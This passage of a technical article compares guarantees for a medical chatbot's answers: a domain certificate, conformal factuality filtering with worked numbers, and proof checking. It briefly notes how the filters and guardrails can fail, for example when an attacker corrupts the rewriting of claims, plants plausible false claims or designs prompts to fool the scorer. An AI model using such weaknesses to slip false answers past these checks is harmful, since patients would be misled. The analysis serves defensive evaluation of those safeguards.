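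One compromise is to rewrite the question and answer as a single claim, as a document check can do, and give the truth check only that claim. An attacker would then have to corrupt the rewriting, for instance by making it replace "methotrexate" with "aspirin". This is probably harder, but there is no proof that it is impossible.

Another option is to refuse any answer that doesn't make sense without its question. The check would then need only the answer, so an answer it rejects would again be rejected for every prompt. This would work best if $L$ were trained to repeat the question's key word, as Emde and colleagues propose. The chatbot would be wordier, and patients would sometimes get a refusal when a three-word reply would have been enough.

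### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose VALID accepts 1,000 medical answers, 100 of them false, and the truth check misses 8% of the false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. These figures are invented.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by VALID | 900 | 100 |
| Refused by the truth check | 45 | 92 |
| Released | 855 | 8 |

The share of released answers that are false falls from 10% to 0.9%. About a third of the answers the check rejects are true.

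The 0.9% figure depends on what people ask. If harder questions made half of $L$'s answers false, and the check's error rates stayed the same, the system would release 475 true answers and 40 false ones, or 7.8% false. The error rates could also get worse. For example, a check that relies on $L$'s own knowledge may accept outdated aspirin advice every time. Someone who steered the conversation towards such subjects could greatly raise the share of false answers. No proven limit prevents this, because each of VALID's limits applies to a single wording.

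The operator can estimate how often released answers are false. If the 1,000 answers were a random sample of ordinary use, and doctors found 8 false answers among the 863 released, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.7% of the answers released in such use are false. Unlike the certificate, this bound concerns truth, but it covers typical prompts rather than all prompts.

### Conformal factuality

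Labelled answers can also set the filter's threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted conformal prediction, a general method for controlling error rates with labelled examples. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

1. Collect $n$ questions of the kind that users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims. Score each claim by how likely it seems to be true, and have people label it as supported or unsupported.
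3. For each answer $i$, record $r_i$, the highest score of any unsupported claim.
4. Sort these values and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the operator will tolerate.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim with a score of $\hat{q}$ or less.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

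With nine labelled answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the eighth smallest value, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the values are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.70. The chatbot then writes that aspirin makes clots less likely (score 0.95), can cause stomach bleeding (0.85) and raises the risk of a second heart attack (0.40). The system deletes the third claim because its score is below 0.70.

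The proof works by counting. The new answer also has a highest-scoring unsupported claim, though nobody knows which one. Its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten values. In eight of those ten ranks, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the system deletes every unsupported claim.

"Equally likely" requires the ten questions and their answers to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally probable. Random draws from the same stream of patients meet this requirement, but a prompt an attacker designed to fool the scorer doesn't.

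#### Truth comes from the labels

The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers the random scores they included as a baseline, and it would also cover scores from VALID's guide. A poor scorer gives some false claims high scores, which pushes the threshold up until the system deletes nearly everything. A style-based score could therefore come with a guarantee about truth, but the answers would be very short.

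The best practical score in their tests was the number of further GPT-4 answers, out of five, that supported a claim. On biographies, about a quarter of GPT-4's original answers had no unsupported claims, and deleting roughly half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On search questions and maths problems, the share started at around 75%. Raising it by about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims for search questions and a tenth for maths problems.

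A claim counts as "supported" if the labellers say it is. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each collection themselves, using Google, and counted subjective claims as supported. Labellers who relied on an old guideline would mark the outdated aspirin advice as supported, and the guarantee would count it as correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates the score that ranks claims from the function that decides whether they are correct, and notes that this function may itself be an entailment model. If it is, the guarantee applies to that model's verdicts.

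The guarantee is also an average. A chatbot could reach 80% overall while doing far better on aspirin than on rare diseases. And it averages over possible calibration sets, so one particular threshold may do worse than promised. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on half of their answers and tested on the rest, the share of fully supported answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. (Much of that spread probably comes from having only 25 answers in each test half.)

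#### Extensions

Several later methods address these weaknesses. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each group of questions, so an operator could require the same standard for questions about rare diseases as for questions about aspirin. The guarantees still assume exchangeability.

Deleting claims one by one works badly for reasoning, because it can leave a true step without the steps that justify it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called coherent factuality, which keeps a step only if the steps it depends on are also kept. The guarantee assumes that the system has a correct record of which steps depend on which, and in practice it may not.

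Another problem is that an empty answer counts as correct, because it contains no false claims. A system that answered one question in ten, always wrongly, and stayed silent otherwise would meet a 10% error target, although everything it told patients was false. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore targets the probability that an answer is correct given that the system answers. In the 1,000-answer example this makes little difference, since the error rate is 0.8% with empty answers included and 0.9% without them.

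Deletion also conflicts with VALID, because the certificate covers the text that $L$ wrote and not an edited version. Suppose $L$ includes C, the tax deadline, among several doubtful medical claims, and the whole answer passes VALID's test because most of it reads like medicine. The truth check then deletes the medical claims and keeps C, which is true. The user receives C, and the certified limit of $10^{-14}$ for C no longer applies.

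A method that accepts or rejects whole answers avoids this. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) draw 20 answers to each question and multiply the scores of the claims in each answer. They then choose at random among the answers whose product is above a calibrated threshold. The system can abstain, and does so more often when few answers qualify.

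If the system also discarded every candidate that failed VALID's ratio test, both guarantees could hold at once. A user can receive a particular answer only if it is among the 20 draws, so VALID's limit would apply with $T = 20$. The operator would have to calibrate the truth threshold on the combined system. Emmenegger and colleagues didn't test this combination.

They compared their method with deletion. On maths problems, deletion left many answers incomplete once the target reached 60%, while whole-answer selection did much better. On biographies, the result was mixed. The model acting as judge rated the new method's actual answers higher at strict targets, but it scored refusals so low that deletion came out ahead overall. A biography released by the new method was also slightly less likely to be free of errors than one produced by deletion.

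Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, come closer still to VALID. They use rejection sampling to cap the ratio of an answer's probability under a new model to its probability under an older, safer model. They set the cap using labelled outputs from the older model. An operator cannot choose VALID's $k$ this way, because the method needs a reference model that already keeps errors within the tolerated rate, and VALID's guide is too unreliable for that. In their medical experiment, Prinster and colleagues used a related part of their theory to control the share of false claims among those the system keeps.

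#### When new answers differ from the labelled ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They calibrated a filter on labelled GPT-4 output from Mohri and Hashimoto, then applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the shortfall was large in maths.

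Their second test is closer to B. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the false claims, and the researchers kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. The share of correct answers dropped sharply as they planted more. Planting enough similar falsehoods in the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The scorers couldn't separate the planted claims from true ones well enough, so the threshold had to remove both.

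One result from Chen and colleagues is relevant to the weakness of VALID's guide. One of their scorers had 184 million parameters, the same as VALID's medical guide, and it matched or beat much larger language models on biographies. It was trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, and it received the relevant Wikipedia page with each claim. A small model can apparently help tell true claims from false ones if it has the right training and a source to check them against.

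Even a change in settings can undermine the calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, keeping the kinds of question the same. It varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. When the settings differed from those used for calibration, reliability was substantially lower than tests with matching settings suggested. An operator who compresses the model to cut costs would therefore need to calibrate again.

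### A limit on what a guardrail model detects

*C-SafeGen* keeps the system as it is and uses a calibration sample to limit its average risk. It defines the risk of an answer as

$$R_G(x,y) = 1 - G(\text{safe} \mid x, y),$$

where $G$ is now a guardrail model that reads both the prompt and the answer, unlike VALID's guide. The method averages this risk over a sample of outputs and adds a margin for chance. With 1,000 outputs and an average risk of 2%, the formula gives a limit of just over 3% at 95% confidence. The theorem's wording suggests that this limits the risk of each single output, but the inequalities in the proof limit only the average.

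C-SafeGen also generates safer text by using the guardrail to score the text after each claim and rewriting any claim whose risk is too high. In tests on harmful requests with attack strings attached, the measured risk stayed below the certified limit. These attacks were part of the evaluation, so the result gives little evidence that the limit would hold against a new attack that raises the risk in some other way.

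The same guardrail guides the writing and measures the outcome, so one that misses more harmful content could produce a *lower* certified risk. The experiments concerned harmful content, but a guardrail for truth would have the same problem. An operator could avoid it by having doctors label the calibration sample. The same inequalities would then bound the share of answers that doctors consider false.

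### The guarantees compared

A mathematical proof in Lean has neither a tolerated error rate nor a calibration set.

| | Domain certificate (VALID) | Conformal factuality | Proof checking (Lean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is bounded | The probability of each forbidden answer, one wording at a time | The chance that any remaining claim is unsupported | No probability: the proof either follows from the axioms or fails |
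| For which prompts | Every possible prompt | Prompts like those in the calibration set, on average | Every prompt, since the checker reads only the proof |
| Relative to which standard | The guide model's probabilities and the operator's forbidden set | The labellers' verdicts | The axioms and the formal statement |
| Under what assumptions | No prompt can change the guide's score; the sampled forbidden answers represent the rest | Exchangeability; splitting and rejoining the claims doesn't change what they assert | The checker has no relevant bug; the proof has no gaps or added axioms; the formal statement means what its readers think |
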